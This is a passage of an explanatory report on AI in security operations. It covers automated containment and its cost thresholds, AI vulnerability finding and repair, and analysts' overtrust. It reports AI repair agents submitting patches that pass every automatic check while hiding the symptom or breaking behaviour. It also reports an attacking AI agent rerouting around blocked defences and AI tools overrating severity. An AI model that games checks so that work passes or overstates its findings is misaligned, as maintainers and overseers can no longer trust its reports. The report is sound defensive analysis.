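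Attackers have begun to automate too. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack that CrowdStrike investigated at an Argentine healthcare organisation. One AI agent picked the next task and another carried it out. The network's defences blocked the first attempt, and 29 seconds later the attacking agent switched to a different route. Within another 17 minutes it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse) from the domain controller. An analyst who had to approve each countermeasure would probably not have finished reading about the first attempt before the second began.

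The case for at least some automatic containment is strong. Attacks can spread before an analyst has read the alert, automated attackers change their methods in seconds, and an employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated loses an hour or two. It is hard to justify leaving an attacker on an accountant's laptop until morning to avoid that risk.

The figures need some caution, however. CrowdStrike sells fast automated response, and its average covers only incidents in which it saw the intruder move to another machine. According to Expansión, CrowdStrike didn't attribute the 27-second case to AI. The agents in Argentina came to light because the attackers had left their tools in public folders, so more careful attackers may behave differently. Even CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure, according to Columbus.

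Mandiant found that the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. ITmedia explains that the first group now installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in. This leaves defenders less time to respond, but it doesn't mean that intruders typically reach another machine in 22 seconds.

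Speed also matters less against some attackers. In the same report, Mandiant describes spies who stayed in networks for around 400 days. Nobody had noticed them, so acting half an hour sooner would have made little difference.

Some fast responses don't need AI. A playbook can isolate a laptop in seconds when a known ransomware program starts. AI is useful when the evidence is ambiguous and somebody would otherwise have to interpret it, but it is also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

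### What happened when a model acted alone in a simulation

Canale tested both sides of this trade-off in his simulated company. He used a language model's verdicts on the alerts from a run with 73 attacks to simulate the response under two policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert, with delays modelled on working hours. Under the second, the system immediately isolated the suspected machine or account if the model classified the alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts the model classified as benign, and a person reviewed the rest.

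| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by a person per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16 |
| Of these, on harmless activity | None | 2 |

Automatic action was about three times as fast and needed less than a tenth of the reviews, but it contained only about half as many attacks. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the model wasn't necessarily 20 minutes faster on any particular attack. The human reviewer was modelled as a set of delays and apparently makes no mistakes. Real analysts would make some, so the true gap in attacks contained may be smaller.

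The model probably missed most of those attacks by closing alerts, since the policy also let it do that. If each action answered one alert, it acted on 16 of the 76 alerts a day, sent 6 to a person and closed the other 54. A third policy would let the model isolate machines when it is confident and have a person review everything else. That would take about 60 reviews a day and might keep much of the speed without missing those attacks. Canale didn't test this policy, but a team can let a model isolate machines without also letting it close alerts.

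He also tested a stricter version that acted only at a confidence of 0.95 or more. It averaged 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong. Over the scored period of a day and a half, the looser policy made three mistakes in 24 actions and the stricter one made two in 21. A difference of one mistake is too small to show that the higher threshold helped.

Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel told IT-Online that a business might tolerate immediate action if one or two per cent of the actions are false alarms that somebody has to reverse. Both error rates, about 12% and 10%, are well above that. In one of the simulation's mistakes, the system isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Such mistakes can happen because people fixing an emergency use unusual permissions at unusual hours, much as an attacker would, and cutting them off prolongs the emergency. Canale concludes that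 automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake does little damage.

### When acting at once is worth the risk

How high confidence has to be depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack, C the cost of containing something harmless, and L the extra loss if a real attack continues until a person decides. The expected costs are then:

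- acting at once: (1 − p) × C
- waiting for a person: p × L

Acting at once is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

If the attack is real, containment also interrupts legitimate work, but the person would have ordered it anyway, so that cost appears on both sides and cancels out. Here is the rule with invented but plausible figures:

| | The accountant's laptop | The central login server |
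|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action (C) | £200 | £500,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting (L) | £5,000 | £100,000 |
| Act at once if p exceeds | About 4% | About 83% |

L is the loss caused by the delay, so it depends on how soon a person would answer. If an analyst would decide within minutes, L for the laptop might fall to £300, and the threshold would rise to 40%. The firm could therefore reasonably let software isolate laptops by itself at night but have it ask an analyst first during the day.

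The threshold for the server is high because waiting is assumed to cost less than a wrong shutdown. Someone who takes the argument from speed seriously might reply that an intruder on the login server can soon control every account in the company. If waiting would cost £2 million, the threshold falls to 20%, and always requiring approval for such servers starts to look reckless.

Security teams can respond by reducing the costs. e2e-assure, a security provider, has a person approve every isolation of a domain controller and admits that this is somewhat slower. Its AI prepares the evidence so that the person can decide with one click, which reduces L. Microsoft's partial containment of domain controllers reduces C instead. If blocking a few ports by mistake costs £20,000 rather than £500,000, the threshold for the server in the table drops from 83% to 17%.

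The 4% threshold for isolating a laptop assumes a fixed value for C, the cost of isolating one wrongly, so a firm that isolates hundreds of laptops a day has to recalculate C. The agent in the earlier worked example escalates about 209 alerts a day, and 4.5% of them are real, which is just above the threshold. If each alert concerned a different laptop, isolating them all would prevent losses of about £47,500 a day and cost about £40,000 in wrong actions. The firm would gain overall, but it would cut off about 200 innocent employees every day. With that many calls, the help desk would need longer to release each laptop. If this raised C from £200 to £250, the gain would become a loss.

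The probability has to come from testing, because a model's stated confidence is often wrong. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence in a verdict on the login server, but only 70% of such verdicts are right. Shutting the server down at once then costs £150,000 on average, which is £80,000 more than the £70,000 average cost of waiting for a person to decide. The same error would hardly matter for the laptop, since 70% is still far above 4%.

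Testing is hardest on the machines where it matters most, such as login servers. To be 95% confident that more than 83% of verdicts on these servers are right, a team would need to see 17 correct verdicts in a row, and a single firm might wait years for that many. Planted attacks can't replace these cases, because they measure how many attacks the agent catches, whereas precision, the share of its verdicts that are right, also depends on how often harmless activity sets it off. A vendor with thousands of customers could collect enough cases, so a buyer should ask for the agent's precision on login servers specifically.

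### When security software harmed the systems it protected

The rule treats each mistake as a separate event, but software can make the same mistake on every machine at once, as security products did long before language models.

In April 2010, McAfee sent its customers an antivirus update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP, the antivirus software removed or quarantined the file, and the machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee soon withdrew the update, but machines that were offline couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. This is the closest case here to a wrong containment by AI, because the software misclassified a harmless file and acted without human approval. If McAfee had sent the update to a small group of customers first, the restarts would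 have exposed the error before it reached everyone else.

Sophos had a similar failure in September 2012, when its antivirus software began to flag the updating programs of many products, including its own, as malware. Where customers had set the software to move or delete anything it flagged, it disabled the updater that should have delivered the correction. A system that can isolate machines therefore needs a fixed list of things it may never act on, starting with the tools that would undo its mistakes.

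A faulty update caused the largest failure, the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. No AI decided to shut anything down. CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the update relied on 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

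CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could receive the corrected file. Staff had to start them in recovery mode and delete the faulty one, often after finding the key to an encrypted disk. It took about ten days for 99% of the affected software to come back online.

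Many customers had set the software to stay one or two versions behind so that others would run into faults first. That setting applied to new versions of the software but not to this type of file, which went to everybody at once. If CrowdStrike had started with one machine in a thousand, the same error would have crashed about 8,500 machines, and losing contact with them would have been a reason to stop the release. The company has since started releasing these files in stages and letting customers control when they receive them.

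Staged rollouts take time, so security vendors are tempted to skip them for updates against new attacks. Teams may be tempted to do the same with an AI system that can isolate machines, but a new model or a changed prompt may alter its decisions across the whole company overnight. The change should run in audit mode first, then on a few laptops whose users can easily reach the help desk. The team should also practise releasing a machine that can no longer reach the security service, since that was the slow part of recovery in 2010 and 2024.

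A limit on how many machines the system may isolate per hour would keep a bad change from shutting down the company. It would also stop the system partway through a real ransomware outbreak, so someone with the authority to lift the limit has to be reachable at all times.

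## When AI finds and repairs software flaws

Isolating a machine stops an attack that has already begun, while repairing the flaw that let the attacker in prevents further attacks through it. There is usually time to check an AI's repair before anyone installs it. The flaws discussed here are vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker could exploit, rather than ordinary bugs.

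An AI system proposes a flaw, proves that it is real, writes a repair and tests it. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the program, then accepts or rejects the result. Software can check part of each step:

| Step | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a flaw | The code named in the report exists | The reasoning is sound |
| Prove it | A given input crashes the program every time | An attacker could supply that input and gain something by it |
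| Write a repair | The repaired program still builds | The repair removes the cause of the crash |
| Test the repair | The crash is gone and the existing tests pass | Nothing outside the tests has changed for the worse |
| Accept and release it | The repair fits the current version of the code | The change suits everybody who uses the program |

Much of the evidence comes from open-source programs, whose code anybody can read and reuse. Their maintainers are often volunteers.

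### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI systems doing this work unaided is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching programs written in C and Java. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them based on old ones but written afresh so that they wouldn't be in the language models' training data. A system proved that a flaw existed by supplying an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. Repairing a flaw earned three times as many points as proving one.

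According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43. DARPA describes the 43 as 68% of the flaws found, but they are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 repairs for such flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 25 real flaws and 12 repaired. They had the full competition data, though many work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

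DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" means one successful submission, such as a proof, a repair or a verdict on another tool's warning. Finding and repairing a flaw cost much more. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired. A single system would probably cost less per flaw, because the teams often repaired the same ones.

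Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs until something crashes, on the relevant parts of the code. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, which suggests that about half were easy to find. The finalists proved 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, mostly thanks to language models. A model can work out how to build a valid PDF or spreadsheet that reaches the faulty code, which random changes would almost never produce. Reliability mattered as much as skill, because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through and the winner built most of its lead after that.

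DARPA then paid finalists to work on software in actual use. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities there, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### Why a crash is better evidence than an argument

A maintainer can confirm a reported crash by running the program on the supplied input, whether a person, a fuzzer or a language model found that input. If a report contains only a written argument that a flaw exists, the maintainer has to read the code, because the argument may overlook a check elsewhere in the program or describe a function that doesn't exist.

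In a small test within the competition, teams had to judge 13 warnings of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, 8 of which were valid. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 right, compared with the 8 that a system would have got by calling every warning valid. Three other teams relied mainly on matching each warning to a crash, and 14 of their 16 answers were right. However, they had no way to reject a warning, because failing to produce a crash doesn't prove that the code is safe.

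This difference explains much of the variation in precision (the share of claimed flaws that are real) between AI tools. The rest depends on how maintainers distinguish flaws from ordinary bugs, since a crash alone doesn't show whether a bug counts as a flaw.

### What curl received before and after the tools improved

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that its library runs in about thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of flaws. In 2025 it received a flood of reports that people had written with chatbots. In his talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg describes invented function names and false alarms about the mere use of common C functions. Fewer than one report in twenty was useful.

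The curl project asked reporters to declare their use of AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Anyone the project banned could open a new account the next day. The project stopped offering rewards on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

The reports soon improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that the project was confirming 15 to 16% of them, although almost all showed signs of AI. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects told him they had seen the same trend. Ending the rewards may have put off people who wanted quick money, but Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better tools, according to etn.se's *New problem*. The trend at other projects supports his view, since curl's decision can't explain it. Reports now often include an input that triggers the problem,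 which maintainers can run themselves.

Two scans by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how much precision depends on what counts as a correct report. The first used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws. The second came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for important open-source programs.

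| Reports to curl | Confirmed flaws | Flaws or ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in general, 2026 | 15–16% | Nearly 60% |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |

The Mythos report listed five "confirmed" security flaws in curl. After some hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, almost all of them real. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, but those tools had already been used to remove many of the easier bugs from curl, which made it harder for Mythos to stand out.

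In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the later findings came with inputs or programs that reproduce the problem. That helps to explain why 41 of the 45 were real problems. Only five counted as flaws, however. He complains that AI models now find strange combinations of options that cause trouble but that nobody is likely to use. curl had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw, so it might have accepted a few more a year earlier. One finding was wrong, and following its advice would have replaced correct code with code that created the flaw it warned about.

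A vendor could describe the same scan as 91% or 11% precise. A buyer who hears the higher figure should ask how many of the findings an attacker could exploit.

### Developers' counts and maintainers' confirmations

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's flaw-finding programme had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, and Anthropic knew of repairs for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). People review the findings before they go to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that outside security firms help, and it counts every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produces as a "candidate". A press report may therefore quote the number of candidates, the number that reviewers accepted or the number that maintainers repaired, and these can differ greatly.

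ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports that, as of May, the programme had identified 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real. The confirmed share would understate precision if some of the 6,202 were still waiting for review. Of the 1,726, only 1,094 kept a high or critical rating, so the AI had overrated the severity of more than a third. Developers had repaired 97 vulnerabilities by then.

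A repair is better evidence than a reviewer's approval, because the maintainer knows the program and has decided that the code needed to change. But maintainers haven't necessarily rejected the 4,458 reports without a known repair in November. These may describe flaws that are waiting for attention, claims that maintainers have dismissed, or flaws that they fixed without telling Anthropic. curl's 11% probably underestimates the figure for the rest. Its code has been checked unusually thoroughly, and Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 findings there as low severity, whereas Anthropic's programme gives priority to serious flaws.

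In February 2026, after Anthropic claimed to have found more than 500 vulnerabilities, Malcolm looked up its three published examples (*OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). None seemed to have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and two of the fixes hadn't appeared in a release. He couldn't tell whether the maintainers considered the findings unimportant. The missing entries are weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, since projects sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice.

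Some counts come from maintainers themselves and deserve more weight. Mozilla reported 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser after testing Mythos, according to SecurityWeek. Stenberg says OpenAI's Codex Security and two other AI tools, AISLE and Zeropath, prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He doesn't give separate counts for the three tools, and he thinks "probably a dozen or more" of the findings were vulnerabilities, which means most were ordinary bugs.

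### Models question another tool's alarms but trust its assurances

When there is no crash to use as evidence, many systems give the language model notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. A note may be a warning that nothing checks a certain value, or an assurance that an earlier line checks it. Either kind can be wrong, and Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models detect the errors.

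The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from real programs, each pairing a flawed version with its repaired version. In 16,572 audits, eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI judged functions vulnerable or safe. The code stayed the same, but the notes accompanying it changed. Some notes were true, while others gave a false assurance that a vulnerable function contained the missing check or a false alarm that a repaired function lacked its new check. A model could refute the false notes by reading the code. For example, one false assurance cited a check on line 12, where the code only returned an error value.

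DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes improved its accuracy by only two percentage points compared with no notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

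The model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could spot most false assurances but often didn't check them. It also refuted 45% of the true concerns, so a model that filters a scanner's alarms could discard real flaws.

Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, because a false alarm can't push a model much further if it already calls nearly every function vulnerable. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

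A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. A is zero if both kinds of false note have equal effect, and positive if false assurances have more. A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) across seven models that Liu and Gao had not used when devising the measure. False assurances significantly lowered the detection rates of four of the seven, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

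Rewording the notes did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but by only about 8 on new ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A separate call worked better. It checked every note against the code and then showed the model which notes the code contradicted, which raised accuracy on new functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could also be due to chance.

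The study is a preprint and tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each model saw one function at a time, without the rest of the program. Still, the result resembles that of ALERT-BENCH, where triage agents closed alerts after searches that found nothing. In both cases the models relied too much on signs that nothing was wrong. A team that combines the two kinds of tool should therefore check any analyser result indicating that code is safe before passing it on.

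### Repairs that pass every test and are still wrong

A patch that stops a crash is easier to write than one that removes the cause, and tests may not show the difference. Rerunning the input that demonstrated the flaw checks only one way of triggering it, and the program's own tests cover only the cases someone thought to include.

Zhang and colleagues gave two repair agents the crash report and the crashing input for each of 63 planted flaws, with three attempts at each. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Software checked whether the repaired program built, no longer crashed on that input and passed its tests. Two people then reviewed the repairs that passed all these checks.

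| Agent | Flaws with a repair that passed every automatic check | Of these, flaws with no correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval, a simple security agent | 57 | 26 (46%) |

An agent got credit for a flaw if any of its three attempts was right, so a team that ran it once would probably see a higher share of wrong repairs.

Some repairs hid the symptom. For example, where a program could loop forever, agents set a fixed limit on how many times the loop could run instead of correcting it. Other repairs changed how the program worked. One repair to a tool that unpacks archives was supposed to reject dangerous links, but it also rewrote harmless ones. Another gave images the wrong colours along their edges. A third removed an instruction that frees memory, so the program would gradually use more and more memory.

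The share of correct repairs varied even more among the finalists' own systems, from 23% to 100%. The two lowest scores, 23% and 32%, came largely from bursts of bad repairs on one or two programs. The winner scored 84%. The team with 100% submitted only repairs that had passed strict filters, including five minutes of fuzzing on the repaired program. Zhang and colleagues think its choice of flaws to repair also helped. Testing against several crashing inputs and fuzzing the repaired program are still worthwhile, because they catch some incomplete repairs without using a reviewer's time.

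Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people still need to review their output. Stenberg says some of the repairs OSS Scanner suggested in November 2026 were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through a long report and write the fix.

In Zhang and colleagues' repair experiment, running the models cost about $341, while checking the repairs by hand took two person-weeks.

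### Maintainers' time is the bottleneck

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 known repairs, according to a message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported another 3,491 and learned of another 532 repairs. New reports outnumbered new repairs by more than six to one, and the number of vulnerabilities without a known repair roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports were too recent for anyone to have dealt with them.

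According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic attributes the low number of repairs to an overloaded security ecosystem. The company has an interest in that explanation, because the alternative is that maintainers consider many of its findings unimportant. The curl project's experience supports both explanations. One scan left it with 41 real problems to handle, most of them trivial for security, and 11 were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

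Better reports have made curl's workload heavier. Maintainers only have to refute a false report, but for a true one they must fix the flaw, publish a notice and release a new version. After each release, other researchers use AI to look for gaps in the fixes and for similar mistakes nearby. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In April he had expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81.

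The maintainers responded by accepting no vulnerability reports throughout July. On his blog (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026), Stenberg says the relief was almost immediate and the team finally had time for other improvements. He knew of no harm to users but admitted it was too early to be sure. In the autumn the project brought forward a release to fix one serious flaw, along with 21 lesser ones. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess and repair them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

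A software fix protects only those who install it. Stenberg recounts a meeting with a large American power-infrastructure company that had found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows machine and asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another program had installed it and only that program's maker could safely replace it. Even a correct fix from curl would not have protected that machine until the maker replaced the library.

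A firm that scans its own software with AI can face the same backlog. It should work out how many repairs its staff can review and install each week before deciding how often to scan. Staff will also need time to sort the findings, because the AI's severity ratings are often too high.

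## How people come to trust the system too much

Overtrust tends to develop when reviewers rarely find mistakes, even if they are neither lazy nor naive. Analysts who review the alerts an agent has closed hardly ever find a mistake, whereas maintainers who review an AI's software repairs often do, so they keep looking.

### Why checking stops paying for the analyst

The agent in the earlier worked example closes 9,791 alerts a day, and one of them comes from a real attack every two days. An analyst who takes five minutes to check each closed alert would need about 1,630 hours, roughly a working year, to find one mistake. She has to do the checking, but the firm suffers most of the loss from a missed attack.

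The analyst also risks little by going along with the agent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. If she reopens a closed alert and cuts off a server needlessly, everyone knows she did it, but if she leaves the alert closed and misses an attack, she can point to the agent's verdict.

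A more accurate agent can make people check less. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, an agent misses 10 of 100 attacks and a wary reviewer catches 8 of those, so 2 get through. If a better agent misses 4, but a reviewer who trusts it catches only 1 of them, 3 get through.

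In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, pointed out that engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A SOC shift usually lasts much longer than that. Bainbridge drew on research such as Norman Mackworth's in the 1940s, in which volunteers watched a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the pointer and missed more of them after the first half-hour.

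### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the system, such as isolating an accountant's laptop because the agent wrongly flagged her login from holiday as a stolen account. An error of omission is failing to act on a threat because the system raised no alarm.

Errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, are harder to study than errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. Researchers can easily show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it, but they cannot as easily measure what people would have found if the system had alerted them. A wrong "harmless" verdict has features of both errors, since the analyst follows the advice and misses an attack as a result.

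### Experiments outside security

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI. The researchers had written these figures themselves, and they scored participants on seven of them, four of which were wrong. Half of the participants only had to reject a wrong figure, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias.

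The extra work had only a small effect, and it didn't make people less accurate overall. Participants who had to supply the right figure scored 68%, compared with 66% for the others, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, which they could spot by looking at the table. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, they caught only 31%. An analyst is likewise more likely to notice a wrong network address than a wrong interpretation of genuine log entries. The models in Canale's simulation made the second kind of mistake, citing real events but misinterpreting them.

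Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week before the task. Those sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Training may help too. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, skill at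 the task and background in AI.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but military training may not be the cause. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT became popular, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it doesn't show whether cadets would also be better at noticing what an AI had failed to flag.

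### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

The best evidence from security comes from a trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which judges suspicious emails that employees report. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts judge 25 real emails each. One group worked without AI, while another saw the agent's verdict and could read its explanation. A third group got the emails in an order the agent chose but didn't know an AI was involved. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

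The product closes emails that it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the ones it flags as malicious. If the agent made no mistakes, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. With a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails, the gain was about threefold. In both cases, 83% of the improvement came from not having to read the emails it closed.

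A study can only measure overtrust if the AI is sometimes wrong. The agent in this study had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue included one harmless email labelled "malicious" and one malicious email labelled "harmless". The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| Agent's verdict | Misjudged without AI | Misjudged with AI |
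|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 18% | 12% |
| "Malicious", planted error | 48% | 54% |
| "Harmless", correct | 35% | 14% |
| "Harmless", planted error | 17% | 46% |

Bono writes in the abstract that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The table supports this, since the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. But the abstract leaves out the result in the last row. Among analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) of those working without AI. Analysts with AI reached these emails slightly later in the queue on average, so tiredness may explain a little of the gap.

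The scoring system helps explain why analysts accepted the agent's verdicts. They earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, and their pay depended on both points and speed. In each queue, the agent labelled 20 emails "harmless", 19 of them correctly. An analyst who accepted all 20 labels without reading the emails would have earned 19 points. An analyst who checked them as accurately as the group without AI would have earned about 16 on average and taken much longer. Checking would have earned more points only if a caught attack had been worth more than about eight.

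Analysts in the AI group also knew that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right, so trusting those verdicts was a sensible way to earn money. But doing the same at a company would protect it poorly, because one successful phishing email can cost far more than eight false alarms.

Showing analysts the emails that the agent considers harmless may be more useful than Bono concludes. He sees little benefit in it because analysts usually agree with the agent, but even those who had seen a wrong "harmless" verdict caught 54% of the planted attacks. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements, analysts who see only the flagged emails would catch about 70% of all attacks, while analysts who review everything would catch about 81%. A firm has to weigh those 11 extra attacks in every 100 against the time it takes to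 read all the harmless emails.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's study of 148 analysts

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), AI assistance made analysts 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurate. The Alliance, a non-profit industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts by hand or with a product from Dropzone AI. Dropzone is a corporate member and supported the project, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says in its announcement that the company had no influence on the content.

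Published accounts agree about the gain in speed but disagree about the size of the gain in accuracy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with AI and 68% without it for an alert about cloud storage, and 85% and 63% for one about failed logins, so the "22 to 29%" would be percentage points. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) puts accuracy without AI at 86% and 81%, which reduces the gaps to 11 and 4 points.

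AI also seemed to help people stay thorough. Between the first alert and the second, the share of expected steps that participants covered fell by 29% among those working by hand and by 16% among those with AI. The Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but the second alert was a different task and may have been harder.

None of these figures measures overtrust. Participants had to confirm an alert that did need attention, and the Alliance's summaries don't mention any planted AI errors. If the AI was right both times, a participant who copied its answer without reading anything would have scored perfectly on accuracy.

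Virtualization Review takes the participants' stated confidence as a sign that they didn't rely on the AI too much, since confidence was about the same with and without AI (3.6 to 3.7 out of 4). But 15% of the AI group reached the wrong conclusion about the failed logins while the group's average confidence remained close to the maximum, so high confidence doesn't rule out overreliance. Of those who used Dropzone's product, 94% viewed AI more positively afterwards. This may be a concern, because in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with favourable views of AI missed more of its errors.

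### Four months in a university's SOC

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university for *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. They built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report on each alert, and other analysts used it during the last four months. The study covers 108 of these analysts' tickets, which record an alert and its outcome. Six analysts took part, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work, so no vendor had an interest in the result, although the researchers were studying their own tool.

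The analysts reused some or all of the AI's text in 91% of tickets. That may sound like rubber-stamping, but they kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. The published counts imply that they treated its verdicts as follows:

| AI's verdict | Closed as harmless | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
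| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

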